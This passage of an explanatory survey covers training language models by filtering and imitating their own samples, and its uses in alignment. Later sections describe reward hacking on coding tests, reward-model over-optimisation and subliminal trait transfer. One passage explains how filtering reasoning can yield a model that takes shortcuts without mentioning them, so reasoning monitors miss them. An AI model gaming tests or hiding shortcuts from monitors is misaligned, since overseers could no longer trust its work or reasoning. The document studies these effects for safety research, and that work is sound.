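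Because the stages share a loss, they can overlap. Song and colleagues trained a model with 124 million parameters on reasoning puzzles, either in separate stages or with some of the worked examples mixed into both the general text and the reinforcement learning. The best mixed schedules reached higher final accuracy than the best staged one, including on puzzles larger than any in training, but staged training was more accurate at intermediate computing budgets.

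This is mainly evidence for mixing the data, which a developer could also do by adding two separate losses. When Song and colleagues tried this, the sum often did better than the single loss on one of their three tests.

They also compared MaxRL with REINFORCE on a 760-million-parameter model trained on mathematics problems. REINFORCE was more accurate on a single attempt, while MaxRL solved more problems at least once in repeated attempts. REINFORCE also preserved more of the model's earlier abilities. Since the two methods differ only in how they weight the questions, this weighting affects more than the speed of training.

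### A lower bound for old samples

Many versions of the loop sample once and then take thousands of training steps, so the identity applies only at the start. A weaker result covers the rest of training. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) shows that imitating filtered data maximises a lower bound on the expected reward. Zhu and colleagues set out the proof step by step. It relies on the inequality $u \ge 1 + \log u$, which holds for any positive $u$.

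Let $\pi$ be the policy that produced the samples and $\pi'$ the policy in training. Setting $u = \pi'(y)/\pi(y)$ gives

$$p' = \sum_{y\ \text{correct}} \pi(y)\,\frac{\pi'(y)}{\pi(y)} \;\ge\; p + \sum_{y\ \text{correct}} \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi'(y)}{\pi(y)}.$$

Only $\log \pi'(y)$ depends on the new policy, so raising the right-hand side means imitating the correct answers.

The bound is close to the true pass rate only while the policy stays near its starting point. In the earlier example with two correct answers, the pass rate starts at 0.10. If training makes both answers 10% more probable, the true pass rate is 0.11 and the bound is 0.1095. If training makes both answers ten times as probable, the true pass rate is 1 but the bound is only 0.33. The older bound that Dayan and Hinton derived from expectation-maximisation leads to the same imitation step and is never looser. In the tenfold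 case, it is 1.

To tighten their bound, Qin and Springenberg weight each example by how much more probable it has become since the model sampled it. If the weights use the current policy's exact probabilities, the update becomes the policy gradient again. They report 66.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. A later paper that proposes a rival method, *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025), reports a small gain over plain imitation, with an average on five mathematics benchmarks of 31.86 for the weighted version and 30.28 for plain imitation. In some other tests the weighted version did worse.

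### Wrong answers in old samples

With old samples, penalising wrong answers is no longer equivalent to imitating correct ones. Suppose a wrong answer had probability 0.1 when the model produced the batch, and training has since reduced this to 0.001. A fresh batch would contain the answer a hundredth as often. The old batch still contains it at the original rate, so training keeps pushing its probability down as if it were common. This push has no limit, as with the robotics textbook's negative weights on recorded data.

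Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) show in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* that this can eventually ruin a model. Imitating only the correct answers avoids the problem, because a probability cannot rise above 1. This stability helps explain why filtering works well even when developers rarely collect new samples. But filtering wastes the computation spent on wrong answers. It also keeps the model closer to the policy that produced the samples, so the model makes less progress before it needs new ones.

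Their own method imitates correct answers in the usual way but reduces the penalty on a wrong answer as that answer becomes rarer. In the example, the penalty would fall to a hundredth of its original size. They tested the method by training an 8-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems, using increasingly outdated samples. Plain REINFORCE became much less accurate and PPO stopped improving, while the new method kept improving.

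### RAFT against GRPO

In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong and colleagues tested how much a method loses by ignoring wrong answers when its samples are nearly fresh. In each round, the current model gave four answers to each of 1,024 mathematics problems, drawn from a pool of about 860,000. RAFT trained only on the correct answers, while REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO also used the wrong ones. A variant called RAFT++ corrects for changes in the policy within a round and limits the size of each update. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics tests.

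| Method | Qwen, 7 billion parameters | Llama, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6% | 14.0% |
| RAFT | 49.9% | 26.3% |
| RAFT++ | 52.5% | 27.5% |
| REINFORCE | 52.9% | 23.4% |
| PPO | 51.8% | 27.0% |
| GRPO | 53.9% | 29.4% |

On the Qwen model, RAFT achieved 87% of GRPO's improvement and RAFT++ achieved 95%. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but it slowed after about 100 rounds, and GRPO overtook it.

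Xiong and colleagues link the slowdown to a loss of entropy. Entropy, the average of $-\log \pi(y)$ over the policy's own samples, measures how spread out the policy's distribution is. A policy that answers A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time has an entropy of 0.50, and one that always answers A has an entropy of 0. The RAFT++ model's entropy fell much faster than the GRPO model's. Once its entropy was low, the RAFT++ model rarely produced new approaches, so the filter had little new to select.

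This loss can be reduced without learning from wrong answers. When Xiong and colleagues allowed larger increases in probability in each update, the entropy stayed more stable and RAFT++ did better late in training.

They also asked why GRPO outperforms REINFORCE. Their REINFORCE scores wrong answers −1, so when all four sampled answers to a question are wrong, it makes all four less likely, while GRPO makes no update from them. Dropping such questions improved REINFORCE more than any other single change. This doesn't fully explain GRPO's advantage, because subtracting each question's average reward also cancels these updates but did not help on its own.

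Dividing by the standard deviation, the step that gives GRPO its arcsine objective, made little difference, but the experiment could hardly have shown a difference with only four answers per question. The standard deviation is almost the same whether one, two or three of the four are correct, so the division changes the relative weights of these questions by at most 15%. With 16 answers, it can change them by a factor of two.

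### RFT against GRPO

The gap was wider in *Is it RL or Data?*, where Lakshya Chaudhry compared GRPO with a version of RFT that samples only once. Each problem gives a range of whole numbers, such as 3 to 51, and a series of instructions, such as keeping the even numbers, squaring them and reporting the median. Every answer is a whole number, so a program can check it exactly.

Chaudhry trained a model with 4 billion parameters on three sets of problems: 100 easy ones, 100 of mixed difficulty, and the 73 from the mixed set that the model initially solved in one to seven of eight attempts. RFT and GRPO used the same problems and the same checker. RFT drew 192 answers to each problem from the original model and trained on the correct ones, while GRPO drew new answers at each of 300 steps. To make the comparison fair to RFT, Chaudhry tried nine combinations of settings for it on each set of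 problems and only one for GRPO. Chaudhry also recorded the main predictions before training began.

The table shows results for the set of 73 problems. The first column gives results on 300 new problems when the model always chooses its most probable next token. The second gives results on the same problems with random sampling. The third is the share of 100 of these problems that the model solved at least once in 64 random attempts.

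| Method | Most probable answer | One random answer | At least one of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.3% | 42.5% | 98.0% |
| RFT, one round | 66.9% | 51.2% | 95.3% |
| RFT, three rounds | 70.1% | 58.5% | 96.7% |
| GRPO | 77.8% | 76.3% | 96.7% |

GRPO led one-round RFT by 10.9 percentage points. Sampling again from the newly trained model before the second and third rounds narrowed the gap by 3.2 points. GRPO drew more samples than RFT on this set, but it also led by 8.4 points on the easy set and 9.2 on the mixed set, where both methods drew the same number of samples.

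The remaining 7.7 points have several possible causes. GRPO learned from wrong answers, refreshed its samples 300 times and used a higher learning rate. The two methods also weighted problems differently. RFT kept every correct answer, so only 595 of its 7,961 examples from the mixed set came from hard problems. Most of GRPO's gain over the original model on that set came from hard problems. Limiting the examples per problem might therefore have narrowed the gap, but Chaudhry did not test this.

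Some of the smaller differences are uncertain, because running the same model on a different machine changed its accuracy by up to 2.3 points, not far below the gain from extra rounds. RFT's improvement on random answers may also come from formatting, since rewarding the model for stating a clear final answer, right or wrong, raised the second column to 60.3%.

The experiment covers one artificial task and one model, with three runs per method. Its results are compatible with those of Xiong and colleagues, who ran RAFT with new samples in every round and a far larger set of problems. Together, the two studies suggest that filtering comes close to GRPO when it samples often and falls well behind when it samples only once.

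### Reliability and diversity

GRPO trained Chaudhry's model to reliably solve problems it had previously solved only occasionally, but did not enable it to solve more problems in 64 attempts. One would expect this of a method that only moves probability among answers the model can already give.

Training can also make a model solve fewer problems when it is given many attempts at each, even as it solves more on a single attempt. Xiong and colleagues found that GRPO kept a model's answers more varied than imitating only correct answers did. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Xinyu Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result. According to Chaudhry's summary, training only on correct answers raised accuracy on one attempt but lowered the chance of success in many, while training only on wrong answers often matched GRPO.

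But using wrong answers is not enough to preserve variety. In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Tajwar and colleagues trained a small model for up to 50 passes over the same school mathematics problems. GRPO reached its best single-attempt accuracy after about 10 passes, and its success rate when allowed many attempts fell far below the original model's. MaxRL improved more slowly but overtook GRPO after about 30 passes, and its success rate with many attempts stayed above the original model's for much of the training. Both methods make wrong answers less likely, so the difference must come from how they weight the questions. Tajwar and colleagues suspect that GRPO's heavy weight on very easy questions partly explains the difference, but they have not tested this.

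### Differences in name and differences in result

An imitation method and a reinforcement learning method make the same update on average if the samples come from the current model, the rewards are binary and both methods weight the samples in the same way. Under these conditions, REINFORCE matches filtering that pools all the correct answers, and MaxRL matches filtering that gives each question equal weight.

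The best-supported practical difference is how a method weights its questions, because the comparison between MaxRL and REINFORCE changes only that weighting. Fresh samples probably matter a good deal too, because the identity requires them and RFT improved with more rounds. But the extra rounds also added training, so the separate effect of fresh samples is unclear. Wrong answers have no separate effect in the exact average, so they can help only when batches are small or samples are older.

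No experiment here fully separates these causes. A decisive one would run both filtering and GRPO with new samples at every step and the same weight on each question, so that only the use of wrong answers differed. It would also need larger models, since none tested here had more than 8 billion parameters.

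## Filtering and imitating as an alignment technique

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as people intend, took up the loop for reasons other than raising accuracy. Almost anything can serve as the filter, including a person's judgement, a preference model (a reward model trained on people's choices between answers) or a written principle. Imitation also keeps the new model near the old one. If a filter accepts a share $p$ of the model's samples, exact imitation multiplies the probability of each accepted output by $1/p$, and no output gains more than that. With a pass rate of 20%, a bad habit that the filter does not test for can become at most five times as common, whereas a method that only maximizes the score has no such limit.

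### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor based a proposal for safer AI on this limit in a 2016 workshop paper. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, announced the paper in *New paper* (2015), which gives the example of a system that tries only to make money on the stock market. If the most profitable strategy also causes a crash, a system that maximises profit will choose it.

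Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, starts from a base distribution $\gamma$ over actions that the designer trusts, such as the actions people take in the same situation. The system ranks actions by expected score and draws one at random from the top fraction $\rho$:

$$Q(a) = \begin{cases}\gamma(a)/\rho & \text{if } a \text{ is in the top fraction } \rho,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

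with a partial share for an action on the boundary. Let $c(a) \ge 0$ be the harm that action $a$ does. Since $Q(a)$ never exceeds $\gamma(a)/\rho$,

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{\rho}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a).$$

The expected harm is at most $1/\rho$ times that of the base distribution, and the designer does not need to know what the harm is.

Suppose one in 100,000 of the strategies that human traders use causes a crash that costs $1 billion. The expected harm of copying a trader at random is then $10,000. A quantilizer that draws from the top 1% has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a crash with each decision, so its expected harm is at most $1 million. That may still be too much, so the bound helps only if the base distribution is very safe.

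No other rule with the quantilizer's guarantee gets a higher expected score. If the designer knows nothing about the harm, it might come from whichever action's probability grew by the largest factor, so the guarantee requires that no action's probability grow by more than a factor of $1/\rho$. The best distribution under that cap is the quantilizer, which gives the highest-scoring action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next, until the probabilities sum to one.

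A quantilizer is one exact round of the cross-entropy method with elite fraction $\rho$. Repeating the round weakens the limit on how much more common harm can become. Three exact rounds that each keep the top 10% leave the top 0.1% of the original distribution, so harm may become 1,000 times as common. The limit also weakens when a system quantilizes each step of a long plan separately. With five steps at 10%, a harmful sequence can become 100,000 times as probable.

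Replying to readers in the newsletter of the research group Forethought, one contributor called training a quantilizer an open problem. A program can get a quantilizer's guarantee without training by drawing 1,000 actions from the base distribution and choosing at random among the best ten. Training a network on those ten loses the guarantee, because the network fits them only approximately and may behave differently in new situations.

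### Amplification and distillation

A quantilizer needs a score, and for some questions, such as the long-term effects of an economic policy, nobody can score an answer reliably. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a version of the loop that does without one. They called it iterated amplification, and it also goes by the name of iterated distillation and amplification. Four processes run side by side:

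1. A person $H$ receives a question and breaks it into smaller ones. Copies of the model $X$ answer these, and the person combines the answers. Christiano and colleagues write this team as $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)$.
2. A second model, $H'$, learns to imitate the person's decisions, so that it can take over most of this work.
3. $H'$ and the copies of $X$ answer many more questions together.
4. $X$ learns to give the team's answers directly, without breaking up the question.

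As $X$ improves, the team improves too, which gives $X$ better answers to imitate. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls this basic form imitative amplification. In it, a model repeatedly learns to imitate a person who has access to the model.

This is expert iteration with the team as the expert, in place of AlphaGo Zero's tree search. Tree search is used to find winning moves, but here the only standard for a good answer is how people split questions and combine the results. No filter removes bad answers, so the method works only if the team answers better than the model alone.

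According to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025), the safety argument is that every ability of the stronger model comes from human supervision. Dung and Mai point out that the method therefore assumes a model learns its abilities and alignment in the same process. Language models now learn most of their abilities earlier, from general text, so the argument does not apply to them directly.

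Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five artificial tasks, including repeatedly applying a permutation of 64 items. A question about 64 applications can become two questions about 32 each, and so on down to a single application. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers, with about twice the computation per question. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. However, a hand-written program took the place of the person. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments do not show whether people can split up real questions this way, which the proposal requires.

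### Revision in place of a filter

Filtering also fails when nearly every sample is bad. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, faced this problem at Anthropic. They had an assistant trained only to be helpful, which usually gave harmful answers to harmful requests, so a filter would have had little to keep. Instead of discarding those answers, they had the assistant rewrite them:

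1. The assistant answers a request designed to provoke harmful behaviour.
2. A written instruction asks it to criticise its answer according to a principle, such as avoiding anything illegal or unethical.
3. A second instruction asks it to rewrite the answer in light of the criticism.
4. The assistant repeats steps 2 and 3, each time with a principle drawn at random from a set of 16.
5. A model that has had only general training on text learns to give the revised answers to the original requests. The criticism and the instructions do not appear in its training data.

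Bai and colleagues used 182,831 such requests. People wrote about 42,000 of them and a model wrote the rest. Each answer was revised four times. To preserve helpfulness, they also included the assistant's ordinary answers to 135,296 harmless requests in the training data.

The first revision usually removed most of the harmful content. Later revisions raised the harmlessness score further but lowered the helpfulness score. Using more principles made the answers more varied but no less harmful. The criticism was often inaccurate or overstated, and large models did about as well when they skipped it and revised directly.

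In human comparisons, the resulting model was less harmful than the original assistant but also less helpful. A model trained by reinforcement learning on people's judgements of both qualities was more helpful and less harmful than the resulting model. Constitutional AI therefore adds a second stage, which uses reinforcement learning. A model compares pairs of answers according to the principles, and a preference model trained on these comparisons supplies the reward. This stage made the model significantly less harmful than those trained on human feedback.

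Like STaR with hints, the supervised stage is a borderline case of filter-and-imitate training because the model generates the samples with extra text in its prompt, and the training data leaves that text out. The new model learns to behave as the old one did when given the instructions, without needing them in its prompt.

### Keeping the bad text and labelling it

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) applied human preferences from the start of training. An automatic scorer rated each sentence or line of code in the training text, and a program put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model learned to predict the text together with its markers. When generating text, it received the "good" marker first.

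Korbak and colleagues' conditional training is related to the reward-conditioned policies in robotics. It falls outside the filter-and-imitate loop because the text comes from the internet rather than from the model. They compared it with plain filtering, weighting by reward and other methods, using models with 124 million parameters and three goals: avoiding offensive text, avoiding personal information and following a style guide for code.

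The average offensiveness score was 0.0141 with ordinary training and 0.0011 with conditional training. Filtering was the best or second-best method on every goal, but on personal information and code style it reduced general ability more than the other methods did, because the model never learned from the discarded text. Reward-weighted and advantage-weighted regression improved behaviour only slightly and reduced general ability.

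Starting the feedback early also helped. On personal information, conditional training throughout gave a score of 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 when the feedback began halfway through training and 0.0023 when it covered only the last tenth. None of the models was fully safe, and all their scores kept getting worse over ten rounds in which another model searched for prompts that caused bad behaviour.

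### Over-optimising a reward model

The quantilizer's guarantee says nothing about whether a high score means a good result. A reward model makes mistakes, and a filter selects for them, because among equally good answers it prefers those that the reward model overrates. Best-of-n selection gives a clean way to study this, since its distance from the original model has a simple formula. It multiplies an answer's probability by $nu^{n-1}$, where $u$ is the share of the model's answers that score lower, so the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original model is

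$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This is 1.2 for $n = 8$ and 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$. The formula assumes that no answers tie, and it can overstate the distance when a model has few answers to choose from. With two equally likely answers, the divergence cannot exceed $\log 2$, or 0.69. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives examples in which the exact divergence levels off as $n$ grows.

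Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens to the true quality of the answers. Because human labels are expensive, they let a reward model with six billion parameters stand in for people and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on the labels. They then optimised answers against the smaller models while tracking the true score. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the true score followed

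$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and the method, and the second formula is for PPO. The best-of-n score rises until $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then falls, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so they withstood more selection.

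Random errors alone cannot explain the fall. If the score is the true quality plus independent noise with the same variance, and both are normally distributed, half of any gain in the score is real, however strong the selection. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

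This matters for the loop because selection compounds over repeated rounds. The best of 16 answers, each of which is the best of 16, is the best of 256. If the model learned to match the distribution of selected answers exactly, four rounds of best-of-16 with the same reward model would equal best-of-65,536, slightly beyond the range that Gao and colleagues tested. Real training is inexact and moves more slowly, but RAFT ran for 10 rounds or more. The same effect may explain why human raters and the reward model disagreed about the later versions of ReST.

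Penalizing the model for moving away from the original does not solve the problem either. Gao and colleagues used no such penalty in most of their PPO runs. When they added one, the true score at a given distance did not improve, so the penalty acted like stopping training early. They caution that this result may depend on the settings. Retraining the reward model on fresh labels should help more. Under simplifying assumptions, they calculate that dividing the same total distance $d$ among $k$ successive reward models raises the final score by $\beta d \log k$.

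*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the PPO formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, with quality measured by GPT-4's judgements. Correcting for answer length did not remove the overoptimization. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues did not identify an explicit law for the amount of preference data, which leaves open how much more labelling a longer run would need.

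In the second stage of Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues over-optimised the model when they trained it for too long. It became overly harsh or added stock phrases, such as telling people they were "valid, valued, and cared for", to most of its answers to harmful requests.

### A perfect filter and a worse model

Some programs pass their tests by accident, and a better filter would catch them. But a model can also learn something bad from samples that are all correct. The LessWrong post *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout, 2025) describes an experiment with three steps: sample answers with a prompt that encourages cheating, remove the answers that cheat, and train on the rest without that prompt.

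*Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* describes an experiment in which GPT-4o-mini wrote short programs. Each problem came with test cases, one of which was wrong, so a program could pass them all only by treating that case specially. When the prompt told the model to pass the tests even if this required special treatment, it cheated 28% of the time. The researchers sampled ten answers to each problem and looked for an honest one. A language model judged the answers, and a manual check caught two or three cheats the judge had missed. The final training set had 146 examples.

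After training, the model cheated significantly more on new problems of the same kind. As a control, the researchers trained on honest answers without changing the prompt, and cheating fell. The reasoning before the answers may explain the increase, since the filter checked only the final program. Half of the examples mentioned the test cases in their reasoning, 32% expressed an intention to pass the tests, and 20% pointed out that a test was wrong.

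Let $s$ be the prompt that encourages cheating, and let $r(y)$ be 1 for an honest answer and 0 otherwise. The two training runs aim at

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)\,r(y)}{p} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\pi(y \mid x, s)\,r(y)}{p_s},$$

where $p$ and $p_s$ are the shares of honest answers without and with the prompt. Neither distribution contains any cheating, but they can differ in everything that $r$ ignores, including the reasoning. The plain loop uses the first. The second fails the requirement that samples come from the distribution under training, so the experiment is not evidence that ordinary filtering makes models cheat.

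One reader suggested that the filter had favoured problems where cheating was unnatural. The researchers answered that they could usually find an honest answer in ten attempts, even to problems that invited cheating. Another reader objected to their comparison with a model trained only on cheating, because that model had kept the prompt during training. Several asked for a run without the reasoning to show whether the reasoning causes the effect, and the researchers agreed this would be valuable.

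The effect also depends on the starting model. The same 146 examples increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often. In every model, removing the prompt still led to more cheating than keeping it. The researchers tested only this task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they think the effect is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today.

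### Traits in unrelated data

In those examples, a careful reader could at least find suspicious reasoning. Cloud and colleagues (2025) showed that a model can also pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it, an effect they called subliminal learning. In their design, as summarised in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), a teacher model with some trait, such as a favourite animal, produces number sequences, computer code or reasoning. A filter checks this output, and a student model trains on what remains and acquires the trait. In the experiments with numbers, the filter checked the format and removed 23% to 38% of the data.

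The effect also occurs in ordinary language. In *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (2026), a teacher that preferred a particular animal paraphrased texts, and strict filters removed any paraphrase that changed the meaning. When the texts were unrelated to animals, the student's preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points. When the texts contradicted the teacher's preference, the student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. For eagles, the increases were 11.1 and 12.8 points.

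*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student may acquire a related trait as well as the teacher's own, so testing only for the original trait can miss part of the effect. Removing the signal is also difficult. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) looks for it in simple statistics, such as which number a teacher writes first. The experiments in *The Balloon Effect* (2026) included resampling the data to equalise such statistics and banning certain features of the numbers, and the paper concludes in its title that traits "always slip through the channel left open".

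The evidence is strongest when teacher and student come from the same original model, and results across different models are mixed. In filter-and-imitate training, teacher and student always share an original model, because the model learns from its own samples. In the plain loop, the student already has the teacher's traits, so imitation preserves them without adding new ones. The danger is greater when a developer filters samples from a model that has gone wrong and trains a clean copy on them.

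### Filtering the reasoning

An obvious response to the cheating experiment is to filter the reasoning as well as the answer. In the discussion below *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, one of the researchers predicted that halving the mentions of tests would weaken the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and by 70% in the other models. The results also seemed to support training against a monitor that looks for suspicious intentions in the reasoning, but the commenter who raised this idea called it "the forbidden technique".

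Filtering can leave only the hidden shortcuts. Suppose 20 of 100 samples take a shortcut, 12 openly and 8 without mentioning it. Filtering out samples whose reasoning mentions a shortcut removes the 12. A model that exactly imitates the other 88 takes shortcuts about 9% of the time instead of 20%, but it never mentions them, so anyone monitoring its reasoning will find none.

### Changing the prompt and checking the source

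If sampling with a worse prompt than the one used in training makes a model worse, as in the cheating experiment, then sampling with a better prompt should improve it, even in ways the filter does not test. Constitutional AI already does this by sampling revised answers from a model instructed to remove harmful content. A related idea is to sample with a neutral prompt and train with one that permits cheating, so that the model learns any cheating left in the data as a response to permission rather than a general habit.

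Such remedies can also stop a model from cheating by making it worse at the task, so a fair test must measure performance too. *Steering RL Training* compares interventions meant to reduce reward hacking in reinforcement learning, using a task with a deliberate loophole. It counts an intervention as successful only if cheating falls to the level of a model trained without the loophole and performance does not drop.

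When no reader can find a trait in the data, *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests recording which model produced each piece of text and testing that model directly. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) supports this for records of AI agents at work, where both the prompts and the model that produced the data affected what the student model acquired. It tested only supervised training, but that stage may matter a great deal. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from general training on text and supervised fine-tuning rather than from later stages such as reinforcement learning.

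Adding filters helps only if they miss different things. Dung and Mai calculate that ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if their failures always coincide. Two filters applied to the same text are closer to always failing together when the trait leaves no readable sign in that text.

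## Which versions were rediscovered and which were inherited

Calling this history a series of reinventions implies that later researchers worked without the earlier papers. Their own papers offer a partial test, since researchers usually list their sources and discuss related methods. The table covers twelve papers and uses three labels:

- Inherited: the authors say that they build on an earlier version.
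- Knowingly renamed: the authors present an earlier version under a new name, with small changes, and say so.
- Unconnected: the authors do not mention the earlier version.

If a paper doesn't cite an earlier work, its authors didn't openly use that work, but they may still have heard of it.

| Paper | Year | Earlier versions the authors name | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dayan and Hinton | 1997 | Relative payoff procedure | Inherited |
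| De Boer and colleagues | 2005 | Rubinstein's 1997 algorithm | Inherited; unconnected to Dayan and Hinton |
| Szita and Lőrincz | 2006 | Cross-entropy method | Inherited |
| Peters and Schaal | 2007 | Dayan and Hinton | Inherited; unconnected to the cross-entropy method |
| Anthony and colleagues | 2017 | Policy iteration, imitation of a fixed search | Inherited; unconnected to both 1997 papers |
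| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | Classification-based policy iteration | Inherited; unconnected to Anthony and colleagues |
| Zelikman and colleagues | 2022 | Expert iteration | Inherited |
| Dong and colleagues | 2023 | Best-of-n selection | Inherited; unconnected to expert iteration |
| Singh and colleagues | 2023 | ReST and most of the versions above | Knowingly renamed |
| *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* | 2025 | Expert iteration, STaR, RFT, RAFT | Inherited |
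| Davis and Recht | 2025 | REINFORCE, rejection sampling, GRPO | Unconnected to both 1997 papers |
| Song and colleagues | 2026 | Dayan and Hinton, robotics methods, STaR, RAFT | Inherited |

Nearly all of these authors name an earlier method that theirs builds on, so "reinvention" is the wrong word for much of the history. The missing citations are mostly between fields. Simulation researchers cite other simulation work, robotics researchers cite Dayan and Hinton, and few authors cite both.

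### Two starting points in 1997

Rubinstein published his algorithm for rare events in an operations-research journal in 1997. Dayan and Hinton's paper appeared in *Neural Computation* the same year, so neither could easily have drawn on the other. Dayan and Hinton reinterpreted a learning rule that Hinton had published in 1989.

The two lines then developed in parallel. De Boer, Rubinstein and colleagues cited about fifty works in their 2005 tutorial, including textbooks on reinforcement learning, several papers on policy gradients and a 1992 paper that Dayan co-wrote on Q-learning, a method that learns the value of actions. They did not cite Dayan and Hinton's 1997 paper.

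The tutorial also omits PBIL and UMDA, the evolutionary methods closest to the cross-entropy method. De Boer and colleagues do compare their method with genetic algorithms and with ant colony optimisation, in which good solutions make later ones more likely to follow a similar path. They object that genetic algorithms need a hand-designed encoding and careful tuning of crossover and mutation, while the cross-entropy update follows from a mathematical principle. The objection about crossover and mutation does not apply to UMDA, which uses neither, and for independent bits its update can be identical to the cross-entropy update. The paper that led to UMDA appeared nine years before the tutorial, so timing does not explain the omission. This is probably the best candidate for a rediscovery that the later authors did not notice.

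In robotics, Peters and Schaal describe their method as a generalisation of Dayan and Hinton's. None of their twelve references concerns the cross-entropy method. They set aside random search, such as simulated annealing and genetic algorithms, because it can produce solutions too arbitrary to run on a robot. They might have rejected the cross-entropy method for the same reason if they had considered it.

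### Independent versions

Expert iteration and AlphaGo Zero are the best-documented case in this history of what sociologists of science call multiple discovery, in which several people make the same finding without knowing of one another. The dates support this, and so does an appendix by Anthony and colleagues that lists how the two programs differ. Both groups trained the policy on the search's visit counts, the central idea of the method, but their implementations differed. Anthony's group trained its value network on games played by the apprentice and took one position from each game, while DeepMind used games played by the expert and took every position. Anthony's group also restarted its network from fresh weights in each round and kept the random rollouts that DeepMind had dropped. AlphaGo Zero used about 100,000 times as much computation in training.

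Anthony and colleagues worked independently of DeepMind, but both groups built on the original AlphaGo. Anthony and colleagues drew on DeepMind's 2016 paper about the program for their way of sampling positions and their use of a value network, while DeepMind was extending the program itself. Because the groups shared a starting point, it is easier to explain why they took the same next step than if each had invented the whole method from scratch.

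In a second case, the evidence for independent invention is the authors' own statement. Dong and colleagues describe RRHF, another 2023 method for training models on human preferences, as independent of RAFT and contemporaneous with it. Both methods fine-tune a model on high-reward answers, but RRHF collects its answers from many sources, while RAFT mainly uses the model's own. RRHF therefore does not clearly meet the condition that samples come from the distribution being trained.

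### How language-model researchers found their predecessors

Zelikman and colleagues name expert iteration as an inspiration for STaR and compare their check on the final answer to feedback from an expert. They still present STaR as, to their knowledge, the first technique that lets a pre-trained large language model repeatedly use its own language modelling to improve itself. GPT-f had already trained on its own proofs in 2020. Zelikman and colleagues cite it and the theorem-proving work that followed, but point out that the later work needed formal statements, a way to check proofs, many samples per problem, a separate value model and a starting model already trained on mathematics. They adapted the existing loop to ordinary questions and added hints.

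Zelikman and colleagues noted that STaR approximates a policy gradient and asked for future work on its connection to reinforcement learning. Dayan and Hinton had worked out much of that connection 25 years earlier, and Singh and colleagues applied their analysis to language models in 2023.

In 2023, Dong and colleagues presented RAFT as repeated learning from best-of-n selection, and their related-work section mentions neither expert iteration nor STaR. Hanze Dong and Wei Xiong shared the lead on that paper and, two years later, on *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*. The later paper credits RAFT to Anthony and colleagues as well as to the 2023 paper. The added citation acknowledges that expert iteration came first, but it is weak evidence that expert iteration influenced RAFT, since the original paper explains the idea without it.

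Singh and colleagues did the most to connect the versions. They present ReST-EM as a simplified ReST based on expectation-maximisation, and they describe six other methods, including expert iteration and RAFT, in terms of the same framework. For example, they consider RAFT analogous to iterative maximum likelihood when answers are scored only as right or wrong.

This genealogy has since become familiar. Song and colleagues trace a similar one from Dayan and Hinton through robotics to STaR, ReST-EM and RAFT. Like Singh and colleagues, they leave out the cross-entropy method.

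### Who cites the cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method spread beyond rare-event simulation. In 2005, De Boer and colleagues listed applications to vehicle routing, DNA sequence alignment, project management and reinforcement learning. Szita and Lőrincz cited De Boer and colleagues in their work on Tetris, and Thiery and Scherrer built on their work. Stulp and Sigaud compared the method with robot-learning algorithms in 2012. In 2018, Abolafia and colleagues noted that the queue of best programs they used for program synthesis resembled the cross-entropy method's elite samples.

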